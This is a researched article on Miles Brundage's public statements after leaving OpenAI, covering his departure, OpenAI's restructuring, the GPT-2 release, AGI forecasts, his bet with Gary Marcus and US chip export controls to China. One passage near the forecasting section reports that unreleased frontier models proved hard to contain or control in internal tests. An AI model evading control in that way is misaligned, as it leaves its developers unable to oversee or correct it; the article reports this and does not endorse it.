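# Miles Brundage's interviews and podcast appearances after leaving OpenAI

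## Why Brundage left OpenAI, and how Brundage has spoken about it since

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years there. In his last role, he advised the company's executives and board on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. In podcasts and press interviews since then, he has discussed why he left, how prepared companies and governments are for AGI, how the United States should compete with China, and why outsiders should audit the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

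Brundage came to OpenAI from academia and government. He has a doctorate in the human and social dimensions of science and technology from Arizona State University. According to *Miles Brundage*, a short biography from the think tank IFP, he also worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at ARPA-E, a US Department of Energy research agency. At OpenAI he began as a policy researcher, later ran the policy research group, and ended as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. His teams set up the company's external red teaming, in which outside experts look for problems in a model, and led the work on the first several system cards, OpenAI's reports on a model's risks. He now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits.

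His main interviews since leaving are these:

- November 2024: *Hard Fork*, a New York Times podcast hosted by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, on whether the world is ready for AGI. This is an audio episode.
- 24 January 2025: *ChinaTalk*, hosted by Jordan Schneider, on the Chinese company DeepSeek and competition in AI. Schneider (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage*, published a transcript the next day.
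- 27 June 2025: *The AI Policy Podcast*, hosted by Gregory Allen at CSIS, a Washington think tank, with Chris Rohlf, a security engineer at Meta, as the other guest. CSIS's *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf* gives a timed outline of the subjects and no transcript. The date comes from a listing, Metacast's *The AI Policy Podcast*.
- 15 January 2026: Fortune, on the launch of AVERI. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, quotes Brundage within a news article.
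- 28 January 2026: TBPN, a technology talk show, again on AVERI. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) is a machine-made summary, so it is a poor guide to his wording.
- 14 April 2026: *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast hosted by Alan Rozenshtein, on auditing and on why Brundage left OpenAI. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, come with a description and no transcript.

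On the departure itself the best evidence is written: a long public post and a shorter farewell message to OpenAI's staff.

### The reasons Brundage gave

Brundage announced his decision to leave on 23 October 2024, two days before his last day. He gave three reasons in his post *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* and declined to rank them.

One reason was that the job restricted his research. He had no time for work he thought important, and OpenAI had become so prominent, with so many people reviewing its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. He had helped write several versions of the company's publication rules and still thought some limits were reasonable for a business, "but for me the constraints have become too much." In the post, he doesn't name any paper that OpenAI blocked.

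He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen that way. It is difficult to be impartial about an organisation when you work with its people every day. He wrote that people are right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake, and that they often dismiss its warnings about the speed of progress as hype. He would lose some inside information about the most advanced systems by leaving, but he thought the public evidence was enough to justify urgency.

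The third reason was that he had done much of what he set out to do. In his last role, he began to distinguish OpenAI's readiness for powerful AI from the world's readiness, which includes its ability to regulate OpenAI. He had already told the executives and the board what gaps he thought the company had, and he expected to be more effective at improving the world's readiness from outside.

### Whether the exit was a protest

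Several journalists instead linked Brundage's departure to earlier ones. In May 2024 OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left by August. Rafieyan, in *Another safety researcher is leaving OpenAI*, presented Brundage as the latest to go, and Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* blamed a shift towards profit for pushing longtime researchers out.

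Obsolete's newsletter article *End of an Era* makes the fullest version of the case. It first notes that Brundage resigned soon after reports that OpenAI planned to restructure as a for-profit company to keep $6.6 billion of new investment. It then takes the sentence about publishing constraints to mean that OpenAI was policing his work too harshly. It also quotes a commenter on X who doubted that Brundage had run out of advice for the executives and concluded that he had realized they weren't listening.

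Brundage did complain about limits on publishing, though he called limits of this kind reasonable in industry. The timing is suggestive at best. The commenter's inference is possible, but a simpler explanation for the post is that Brundage had given his advice on one problem and wanted to work on another.

Brundage also wrote much in the post that someone leaving in protest would be unlikely to write. He described working at OpenAI as among the most impactful things most people could hope to do, and recommended it "in many/most cases." He called recent additions to the board steps in the right direction. He warned that companies will not give safety enough attention by default, but added that this was not specifically about OpenAI. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, though he thought OpenAI's leadership would not dispute this.

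Obsolete suggests that someone who thought OpenAI neglected safety might still avoid saying so, because a public attack would put off the safety-minded recruits the company most needed. Brundage's farewell message partly fits this theory, since he told colleagues that they had "only so much time" to improve the company's culture and processes, and that speaking up was an obligation. But the theory treats praise as evidence of hidden frustration, so almost nothing Brundage could have written would count against it. A better reason to read the praise with some caution is that people seldom air grievances in a post like this one. Brundage thanks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for input on an earlier draft, and discloses that the company had offered his next project funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones, with no review of what he published. He had not decided whether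 to accept.

In his farewell message, Brundage mentioned the belief that speaking up at OpenAI has big costs, as an assumption behind what some colleagues had said to him, but he disagreed with it. He wrote that people "almost always assume" that raising concerns is harder than it is. Rafieyan's press account got this backwards, reporting that Brundage had referred to a prevailing sentiment at OpenAI that speaking up has big costs.

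Meyer offered another explanation, largely unrelated to safety. Brundage's job had narrowed over the years. OpenAI had hired senior people with political experience, who had taken over some of his research on near-term policy, and now his economics group was moving to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. This is known in Silicon Valley as "getting layered," and Meyer suggested that losing the economists may have finally prompted him to leave. Brundage did not immediately respond to Fortune's questions, so this remains a guess, though it fits his complaint that he could no longer work on the range of topics he cared about.

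OpenAI's spokesperson was friendly, telling Fortune that independent research would let Brundage "have an impact on a wider scale."

OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team as Brundage left. The economists went to Chatterji and the other members to various teams, while Brundage worked with a colleague, Josh Achiam, to hand some projects to a new Mission Alignment team. Brundage gave no sign in the post of whether he wanted or resisted the breakup. The clearest evidence of how it affected those who stayed is a message to staff from Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with him on policy research and resigned late in 2024. Campbell cited Brundage's departure and the end of the team as reasons to think the mission would be easier to pursue from outside. Campbell no longer saw a place in the company for that kind of work, and was unsettled by changes over the previous year and by the loss of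 so many people who had shaped its culture.

That letter is more openly unhappy than anything Brundage wrote in October, and it shows that OpenAI had less room for a certain sort of policy research after the reorganisation. It is weaker evidence about Brundage's motives, since Campbell was reacting to events that Brundage's resignation had partly set off. "Protest" is too strong a word for his departure on the current record, which shows one acknowledged grievance, about publishing, and a belief that policy research in particular is often better done elsewhere. He thought this was less often true of technical safety and security work.

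### OpenAI's restructuring

Brundage's tone changed within about two months. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019. In late December 2024, it confirmed a plan to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider the interests of employees, customers and others as well as profit. The corporation would fully control the commercial business. The nonprofit would hold shares in the corporation and run charitable work in areas such as health, education and science.

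Brundage saw "red flags" in the restructuring plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). The plan left basic governance questions open, including who would hold which voting rights. He worried more that a rich charity on the side would give the corporation license to become a "normal company." OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone succeeds or fails through product decisions, including prices and safety measures, and a foundation that pays for health projects has no part in those decisions. Leike made a similar complaint more angrily: "Not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI."

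When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, Brundage wrote that the news had worried him at first, because the nonprofit status was part of what had attracted him. According to Obsolete, he was reassured to find that the company had taken many steps to keep the organisation centred on its mission, and that many colleagues had already raised the same concerns. By the end of 2024, those steps were up for renegotiation and fewer of those colleagues remained. Obsolete checked four papers that Brundage had co-written in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of the 29 authors then at OpenAI were still there. His December criticism was therefore largely consistent with his 2019 position, since he was applying the same test to a company that had changed.

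OpenAI justified the plan by saying that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors putting in such large sums wanted ordinary shares. When another group of former employees asked state officials to stop the restructuring, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the nonprofit "will be strengthened" and that any changes would serve the broader public.

OpenAI then revised its plan in May 2025 so that the nonprofit's board would keep control of the new corporation, as Fortune (2025) reported. Before the deal closed that autumn, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign against the plan, still judged the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose but called it a substantial improvement on the original. Directors must now put the mission ahead of shareholders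 in decisions on safety and security, and the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026) still ranked the directors' duty as the most important concession. These terms address much of what Brundage had asked about safety, but not pricing, which he had also raised.

### The dispute over GPT-2

Brundage's sharpest public criticism of OpenAI concerned its release of GPT-2, in which he had taken part. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could produce several coherent paragraphs before becoming nonsensical, in February 2019. It held back the full version because it feared misuse, and some researchers called this a publicity stunt. Weights & Biases' *An Interview With Miles Brundage From OpenAI* lists Brundage's help in devising the release strategy among his most significant work. While at the company, he also appeared on an episode of the TWIML podcast about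 the controversy, which TWIML's *Miles Brundage* lists under the title "Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model."

In March 2025 OpenAI retold this history in a post called "How we think about safety and alignment." It argued that if AGI arrives in one sudden jump, people can only rehearse for it by treating today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. OpenAI said it had taken this approach with GPT-2. It now expected AGI to come gradually, so it preferred "iterative deployment," which meant releasing a system, watching how people use it, and improving the safeguards.

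*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports Brundage's reply on X. He praised most of the post but wrote that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said none of that caution had rested on a belief in sudden AGI. He worried most that OpenAI might come to treat its early caution as a mistake and require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before acting on anyone's concerns, and "otherwise, just keep shipping." He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

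The documents from 2019 support him on most of this, and they show OpenAI releasing one version of the model, learning from it and then releasing another. In August, OpenAI published its findings so far, including that people found the model's text convincing and that more than five groups had already replicated the model. When OpenAI released the largest version, it said it had kept to its schedule, even though other organisations had published larger models in the meantime, to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process."

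"100%" is an overstatement, though. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that OpenAI had revised its stance in May, a few months after the announcement, and only then adopted what it called a staged release. Brundage's reply also omits a difference in purpose. Staged release holds back the strongest version while people study weaker ones, whereas iterative deployment, as OpenAI described it in 2025, relies on wide use to reveal problems. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that learning this way works best when each release differs only slightly from the last, which may not hold for OpenAI's future systems.

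Brundage is a good witness to OpenAI's motives because he took part in the discussions, but he was also defending his own work. Some of his colleagues may well have expected AGI to come suddenly. In its 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledged that it had withheld GPT-2 out of concern about malicious uses, a reason that holds whether AGI arrives suddenly or gradually. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, and Brundage declined to add anything.

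This later criticism does not prove that Brundage was holding back the same views when he resigned, though some people who follow AI safety have read it that way. The GPT-2 post appeared more than four months after he left, and OpenAI had not set out its restructuring plan when he resigned, although reports of one were circulating. He had also said he would leave so that he could speak without a company reviewing his words, and he was now doing so.

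By the time he launched AVERI in January 2026, Brundage was using his experience at OpenAI to criticize the whole industry. He told Kahn he had learned there that companies were working out safety norms on their own, with nobody forcing them to bring in outside experts. "They kind of write their own rules," he said. Kahn names no frontier AI company among AVERI's backers, but AVERI had taken donations from current and former non-executive employees of such companies, who, Brundage said, "know where the bodies are buried."

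The joke is harsher than anything in the farewell post, but Brundage had made the point about rules before. In October 2024 he wrote that regulation left much of the decision-making at frontier AI companies to the people who worked there. At the time, he gave this as a reason for conscientious people to take jobs at OpenAI.

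## What "ready for AGI" means, and how soon Brundage expects it to matter

In his October 2024 post, Brundage used "ready for AGI" as shorthand for being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. He applied it separately to companies, which have to handle their own systems responsibly, and to the world, which has a much larger job. For example, he thought AI might eventually free people from having to work for a living, and that society wasn't prepared for this "politically, culturally, or otherwise." Society could still be unprepared even if every AI company had excellent safety practices.

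He also distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. When he wrote that neither the leading labs nor the world was ready, he was describing the present. Whether they were on track depended on how safety culture developed inside the companies, how regulation changed their incentives, how capabilities advanced and how hard safety turned out to be. He didn't say whether they were on track, though he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

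Headlines announcing that no company was ready for AGI included only the first half of this statement. No company had built AGI in 2024, so "not ready" was close to obvious, just as a student in October is not expected to be ready for an exam in June. Obsolete was gloomy about his departure but quoted the qualification in full.

By 2026 Brundage seemed much closer to concluding that the world was not on track. Buteau's *Lessons from Miles Brundage* quotes a February 2026 post from his newsletter, "We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy." In it he wrote that without much more effort than people were then making, "we'll almost certainly stumble into a lot of bad things" that were avoidable, and possibly into one of the worst cases.

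Brundage is somewhat reluctant to use the term AGI. He calls it overloaded and thinks it suggests a yes-or-no condition rather than a range. At OpenAI, his team had been developing a scale of capability levels, which he hoped to publish. A scale makes the readiness question easier to answer because a company can have adequate safeguards for one level and lack them for the next. With a single threshold, people tend to argue about whether AI has crossed it.

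His later posts add to the case for levels. In June 2025 he wrote that the amount of thinking people get from AI increasingly depends on how much they pay. A model may fail a task on a small budget but complete it on a large one, so the same system could count as AGI only for customers who can pay enough. He had also written, in December 2024, that he saw no obvious "human-level" ceiling. If he is right, AI would keep improving after it matched people, and preparations for human-level AI would soon be out of date.

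### The forecast about remote work

A week after his last day at OpenAI, Brundage appeared on the *Hard Fork* episode *Billionaire Game Theory + We Are Not Ready for A.G.I* (2024), whose title has the same shortcoming as the headlines. According to the episode's description, he gives his view of how OpenAI was doing on readiness and whether people should keep saving for retirement.

In his post, Brundage wrote that within years, not decades, AI could produce enough economic growth for people to retire early and live well, if governments made sure the gains were distributed fairly. Before that, he expected a period when AI would automate remote tasks more easily than others. His short-run worry was about people who badly want work and can't find it.

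According to press accounts of the *Hard Fork* interview, Brundage made a more definite forecast that within a few years, AI could do anything a person can do remotely on a computer. The accounts paraphrase him, so their exact wording should not carry much weight, but the forecast agrees with the post. It is about what AI will be able to do, and employers might take longer to use it.

The best available test of the forecast is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, so a year after the interview the forecast looked poor. But Anthropic later reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored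 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

The best model still falls short on nearly six projects in ten, so it does not yet meet the "anything" in Brundage's forecast. Freelance projects are also more clearly defined than much remote work, because they start with a brief and end with a finished product. Even a perfect score would not show that AI could hold a remote job for a year, with its meetings, changing priorities and unresponsive colleagues. But "a few years" from late 2024 have not yet passed, and the best score has risen sixteenfold in little more than a year, which makes the forecast much more plausible than it was.

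### Why Brundage came round to forecasting

Brundage's argument starts from the claim that AI capabilities are improving very quickly. In November 2024 he noted that AI systems were beginning to beat experts on test questions in physics, chemistry and coding. He expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of catastrophic harm within the next few years at most, which leaves little time to set up new institutions.

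Governments would therefore have to act early, but he thinks most policymakers won't act on a problem until they see it as urgent. He gives the example of COVID, which followed many warnings about pandemic preparedness. So if the situation is urgent, somebody has to convince them of it. AI companies are badly placed to do this because people often dismiss their warnings as hype. That leaves independent researchers, who can measure what models do, project the trends and work out what particular policies would achieve.

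In some areas, Brundage thought only awareness or political will was missing. For instance, he wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute properly so that the government could think more clearly about AI.

This reversed advice Brundage had given a few years earlier, when he told effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, that forecasting AI timelines wasn't necessarily the best use of their time. He argued then that many good policies are good whether powerful AI arrives early or late. He still seems to believe that, but he changed his mind about the politics and now thinks such policies can stall because legislators believe they have decades to act.

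Y Combinator's *A.I. Policy and Public Perception* (2018), an interview from before Brundage joined OpenAI, shows where his earlier view came from. Then finishing his doctorate, he said experts disagreed deeply about how long human-level AI would take and whether the idea was even well defined. His dissertation examined methods for making policy despite this disagreement, including scenario planning, which means thinking through several possible futures instead of settling on the most likely one. He said AI researchers had done no better than survey some experts, whereas international climate science reports attach levels of confidence to their statements and explain how assumptions lead to outcomes.

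He also said that people worried about AI's immediate harms and people worried about its distant ones had more in common than either group tended to notice. Both wanted fair, accountable and secure systems, and some of the same rules might serve both. If so, what governments should do now depends less on when human-level AI arrives.

Even then he liked making forecasts. He told Y Combinator that he had published predictions for 2017 and later checked them for systematic mistakes, which he found "super useful." Asked on the spot for a new one, he gave a 70% chance that AI would be superhuman at the strategy game StarCraft within three years. On a strict reading he was a little too optimistic, since DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top rank in 2019 but the best professionals could still beat it. Brundage used forecasting mainly to correct his own thinking in 2018, but by 2024 he wanted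 it to change how other people thought.

The weakest step in Brundage's argument is the assumption that better evidence will lead to action. He conceded that researchers might make forecasting very rigorous "and yet still see relatively slow policy action." The climate reports he admired in 2018 have been far more thorough than anything in AI, and governments have still moved slowly on climate change. The gradual levels he prefers are probably a better description, but they don't help here because they give legislators no specific date to worry about.

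Brundage wanted AI to have "brakes," meaning well-analysed technical and policy options for slowing progress if that proved wise. He did not say in late 2024 that slowing down was wise. He wrote that nobody had a very informed opinion on whether AI should speed up or slow down.

The argument also depends on outsiders having a reasonable view of the frontier. In 2024 Brundage wrote that there wasn't a large gap between what the labs had and what the public could use. He was puzzled that people in industry found it easier to feel how fast AI was progressing. His claim was plausible for October 2024, but there had recently been a gap. Scott Alexander, of the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, pointed out a few months later that OpenAI had waited a long time before announcing o1, its first reasoning model.

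The claim no longer holds. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees doubted the strongest could be released safely. Public evidence still supports Brundage's call for urgency, perhaps more than ever, but researchers who rely on that evidence will now underestimate what AI can do. Brundage gave up more inside knowledge by leaving OpenAI than he could have known at the time.

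### The bet with Gary Marcus

At the end of 2024 Brundage put money on his expectations. His opponent was Gary Marcus, a scientist and author known for his scepticism about generative AI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of that year:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; answer questions about a new novel; write obituaries and short biographies to the standard of the New York Times, without obvious fabrications; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
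- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases; reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
- **The most accomplished people:** write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human involvement. The two men left out physical tasks, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. A system may be somewhat tailored to a task, but ten entirely separate systems would not count. Each task should need no more than about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. For the proofs, AI must get all 20 papers right. A panel acceptable to both men will decide, with broad discretion.

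Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Brundage wins. At those odds, Brundage's side of the bet is worth taking only for someone at least 91% sure of winning (20,000 divided by 22,000). Each man has promised to donate his share whatever happens, so the winner decides where all $22,000 goes. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, an undated forecast combining 54 people's predictions, gave Brundage a 17% chance.

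Alexander thought Brundage had agreed to terms that were too favorable to Marcus. Marcus's public statements suggested that modern AI was mostly hype, yet he could win the bet even if AI did things that most people in 2024 would have found astonishing. Alexander imagined AI making a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 but not quite managing a Pulitzer-quality book, and Marcus claiming victory. Failing at the book alone would not decide the bet, since Brundage can still win if AI fails at two tasks. But the general complaint is fair, because even if AI succeeds at all six of the easier tasks, Brundage still needs two of the four hardest.

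Marcus's main argument against short timelines is that AI is unreliable. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, he pointed to fabricated answers, erratic mistakes and poor planning, and asked how anyone could expect all of these to disappear at once. One recent measure had found a fabrication rate of 33%. He also cited GPT-4.5, which he said OpenAI had meant to be GPT-5, as a failure after more than two years of hard and expensive work.

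In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus described *AI 2027*, a widely read story of AI rapidly overtaking people, as practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic, because talk of imminent AGI helps them raise money. He wrote that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that even Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, now agreed it probably wouldn't come this decade.

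The point about marketing is weak against Brundage, who had left the industry and was risking his own money. It also fits the recent forecasting record poorly. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders overestimated it only slightly.

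Marcus's point about reliability is stronger. Under Brundage's deadline, models have until the end of 2027 to improve, but several of the ten tasks leave almost no room for error. For example, a model that writes excellent briefs but occasionally invents a case would fail.

The bet is still open, with just over a year to run, and the judges may take months after that. Brundage's chances look better than they did when the two men made it, most clearly in mathematics. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a forecaster's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI had proved dozens of theorems, the forecaster decided that the prediction had failed, but on closer inspection found the case somewhat ambiguous. Such proofs could also help Brundage with the discovery task, if the judges accept a theorem as Nobel-calibre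 even though there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. The results for the books and screenplays are harder to predict, because they depend on taste. If the judges reject both, AI will have to complete all eight other tasks for Brundage to win, including writing the bug-free code.

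## Competition with China: chip controls without a reckless race

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to work through problems in steps before answering. R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1, anyone could download it, and DeepSeek had apparently built it cheaply. The United States had been restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and some commentators concluded from R1 that these export controls were useless.

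Brundage recorded his ChinaTalk interview that same week. He had just complained online about an op-ed's claim that DeepSeek's small computing budget proved the controls didn't matter. The host, Schneider, rushed out the transcript because "terrible takes can't stand uncorrected." Schneider agreed with Brundage on nearly everything, so nobody argued the other side.

### Why R1 did not settle the argument

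R1 did not surprise Brundage much. He had spent months telling people that o1 relied on plain reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers and works out how to reach them. Many had expected a more complicated method. DeepSeek made the simple approach work and published it. Brundage compared these early reasoning models to GPT-2, which was also a big new idea that nobody had yet scaled up. R1 therefore showed that a company with fewer chips could manage the first step, but not how it would do on later, more expensive ones.

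He then pointed out that DeepSeek had named chips as its main bottleneck. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that money was not the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." In the same interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates, Liang estimated that China's best labs needed four times as much computing power as the world's best to get the same results. He attributed one doubling to model design and training methods and another to inefficient use of data. Liang was answering a question about fundraising and had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective.

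More compute also still improves performance. A company can use it to train larger models, run more experiments, generate many answers and keep the best, or have several AI agents check each other's work and vote. American companies had more chips. Brundage doubted that DeepSeek could jump from an o1-class model to the next generation as quickly as OpenAI had. He concluded that the controls were still slowing China down but had not stopped it.

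R1's low cost was open to question. ChinaTalk reported an analyst's guess that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, though the company had publicly admitted to having 10,000 of an older type. Brundage's argument doesn't depend on that guess.

Brundage's main complaint was that critics confused an imperfect policy with a counterproductive one. A policy can fall short of its aim or have bad side effects without being counterproductive, which would mean that it left the government further from its aim than doing nothing. R1 was good evidence that the controls were imperfect, and he accepted that they had probably made Chinese companies more efficient. But to show that the controls were counterproductive, critics would have to argue that Chinese AI would be weaker today if China had been free to buy the chips.

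He added that the controls might be worth keeping even if they had backfired by pushing China to invest more in its own chips, which he wasn't sure had happened. Lifting them would not make Huawei's factories disappear, and DeepSeek would then have both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips.

The distinction is sound, but slowing a rival slightly isn't enough to justify a policy, which could still do more harm than good through effects such as lost sales or diplomatic trouble. Brundage mentioned negative side effects several times in the interview but did not weigh them up.

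### Three thought experiments

Brundage supported the claim about compute with three thought experiments. The simplest was that if having fewer chips makes AI companies better, as the critics' logic implies, the United States should confiscate its own companies' chips. Nobody thinks it should, so scarcity is not an advantage in itself. This refutes the crudest reading of R1, but it leaves out effects that take years. A Chinese company may want Nvidia's chips today, but China may still end up stronger without them, because the shortage gives buyers a reason to put up with Huawei's chips until they improve.

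Schneider asked whether huge computers still mattered if rivals could copy a model through distillation, which means training a smaller, cheaper model on the outputs of a larger one. Brundage imagined that the copying had worked perfectly and both countries had the best possible model at the smallest possible size. They would still need many copies of it to improve cybersecurity, help with homework and work on cancer at the same time, and they would want hundreds or thousands of attempts at hard problems. The country with more chips would therefore get more out of the same model.

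This is the most useful of the three because it separates having a model from being able to run it at scale. It also shows that chip controls won't do much to stop someone who wants help with one cyberattack or one biological weapon, because that takes very few copies of the model, while a national economy needs millions.

Brundage said that an hour of Einstein's time is better than a minute, and he saw no reason why AI should be different. o1 and R1 directly support this claim, since both do better when they reason for longer. But the analogy doesn't show how quickly the benefit of extra time shrinks. If ten hours of reasoning about a problem are little better than one, a country with a tenth of the chips loses little on that problem, though it will have many others that also need computing time.

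### Did the controls backfire?

The best reply to the efficiency objection is that efficiency and chips each multiply the effect of the other. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so American companies can use them on larger fleets of chips. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* reports that Chinese researchers and investors at a closed meeting two days after the interview concluded that no company had enough compute.

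Still, the chip shortage may have pushed China towards a strategy that suits it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) contrasts American labs, which have bet on expensive frontier models, with a Chinese industry that has organised around open models and rapid deployment, partly because of the controls. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that in April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, were Chinese. If influence depends on whose models the world uses, this is a real drawback of the controls. Brundage worried in the interview about China dominating open models, but he didn't count it against the controls.

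The objection about Chinese chipmaking has grown stronger. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* argues that the controls gain American companies a few years but will not hold back Chinese chipmaking indefinitely. Leaked minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors, discussed in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, provide some evidence of this. Huawei had reportedly allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, and Liang was cautiously optimistic about training models on them. But he said DeepSeek was buying them mainly to support a domestic industry, and that larger internet companies needed them more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips." The investors asked more questions about training on Chinese chips than about anything else.

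So Huawei seems to have gained a customer because of the controls, as critics predicted, though that customer still wanted foreign chips. Whether a few years' delay justifies this depends on how much progress occurs in those years. Brundage expects a lot, so delay is more valuable to him than to someone who expects slow progress.

A third objection is that China has caught up while the controls were in force. Asia Society puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14. Stanford researchers measured the American lead at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which displaced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of a coding leaderboard within a day. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested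 that the American lead might have collapsed.

Broader tests show a larger gap. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. V4 looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. But CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public, so developers could not have trained for those.

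On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than V4, which gives it roughly twelve times the odds. On a task that V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. But V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

Kimi K3 also looked less impressive outside the leaderboards, falling well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation, which would fit Brundage's doubts in 2025 about how far copying could take a company. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls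 and a crackdown on distillation.

A lead of seven or eight months is consistent with Brundage's claim that China is "still behind," but it can't show how much of that lead comes from the controls. Despite Liang's comments about money, Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the compute shortage at Chinese labs to limited capital as well as export controls.

### Finer controls and the people to run them

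The controls have also been looser than both sides tend to assume. In 2025 Brundage feared that companies such as Nvidia would use the DeepSeek story to get the controls relaxed. A year later the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not its best, and began considering them case by case. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what the chipmakers had asked for. Few seem to have arrived. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that a Commerce official told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal." By November Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

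Chinese companies had other routes to American chips. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes officials' worry that Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries. In November, Commerce issued a rule meant to stop them from training models in data centres abroad. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the department also began to require licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The narrow gap is therefore poor evidence that strict controls fail, because nobody has tried them for long. Defenders of the policy can also blame any disappointing result on leaks.

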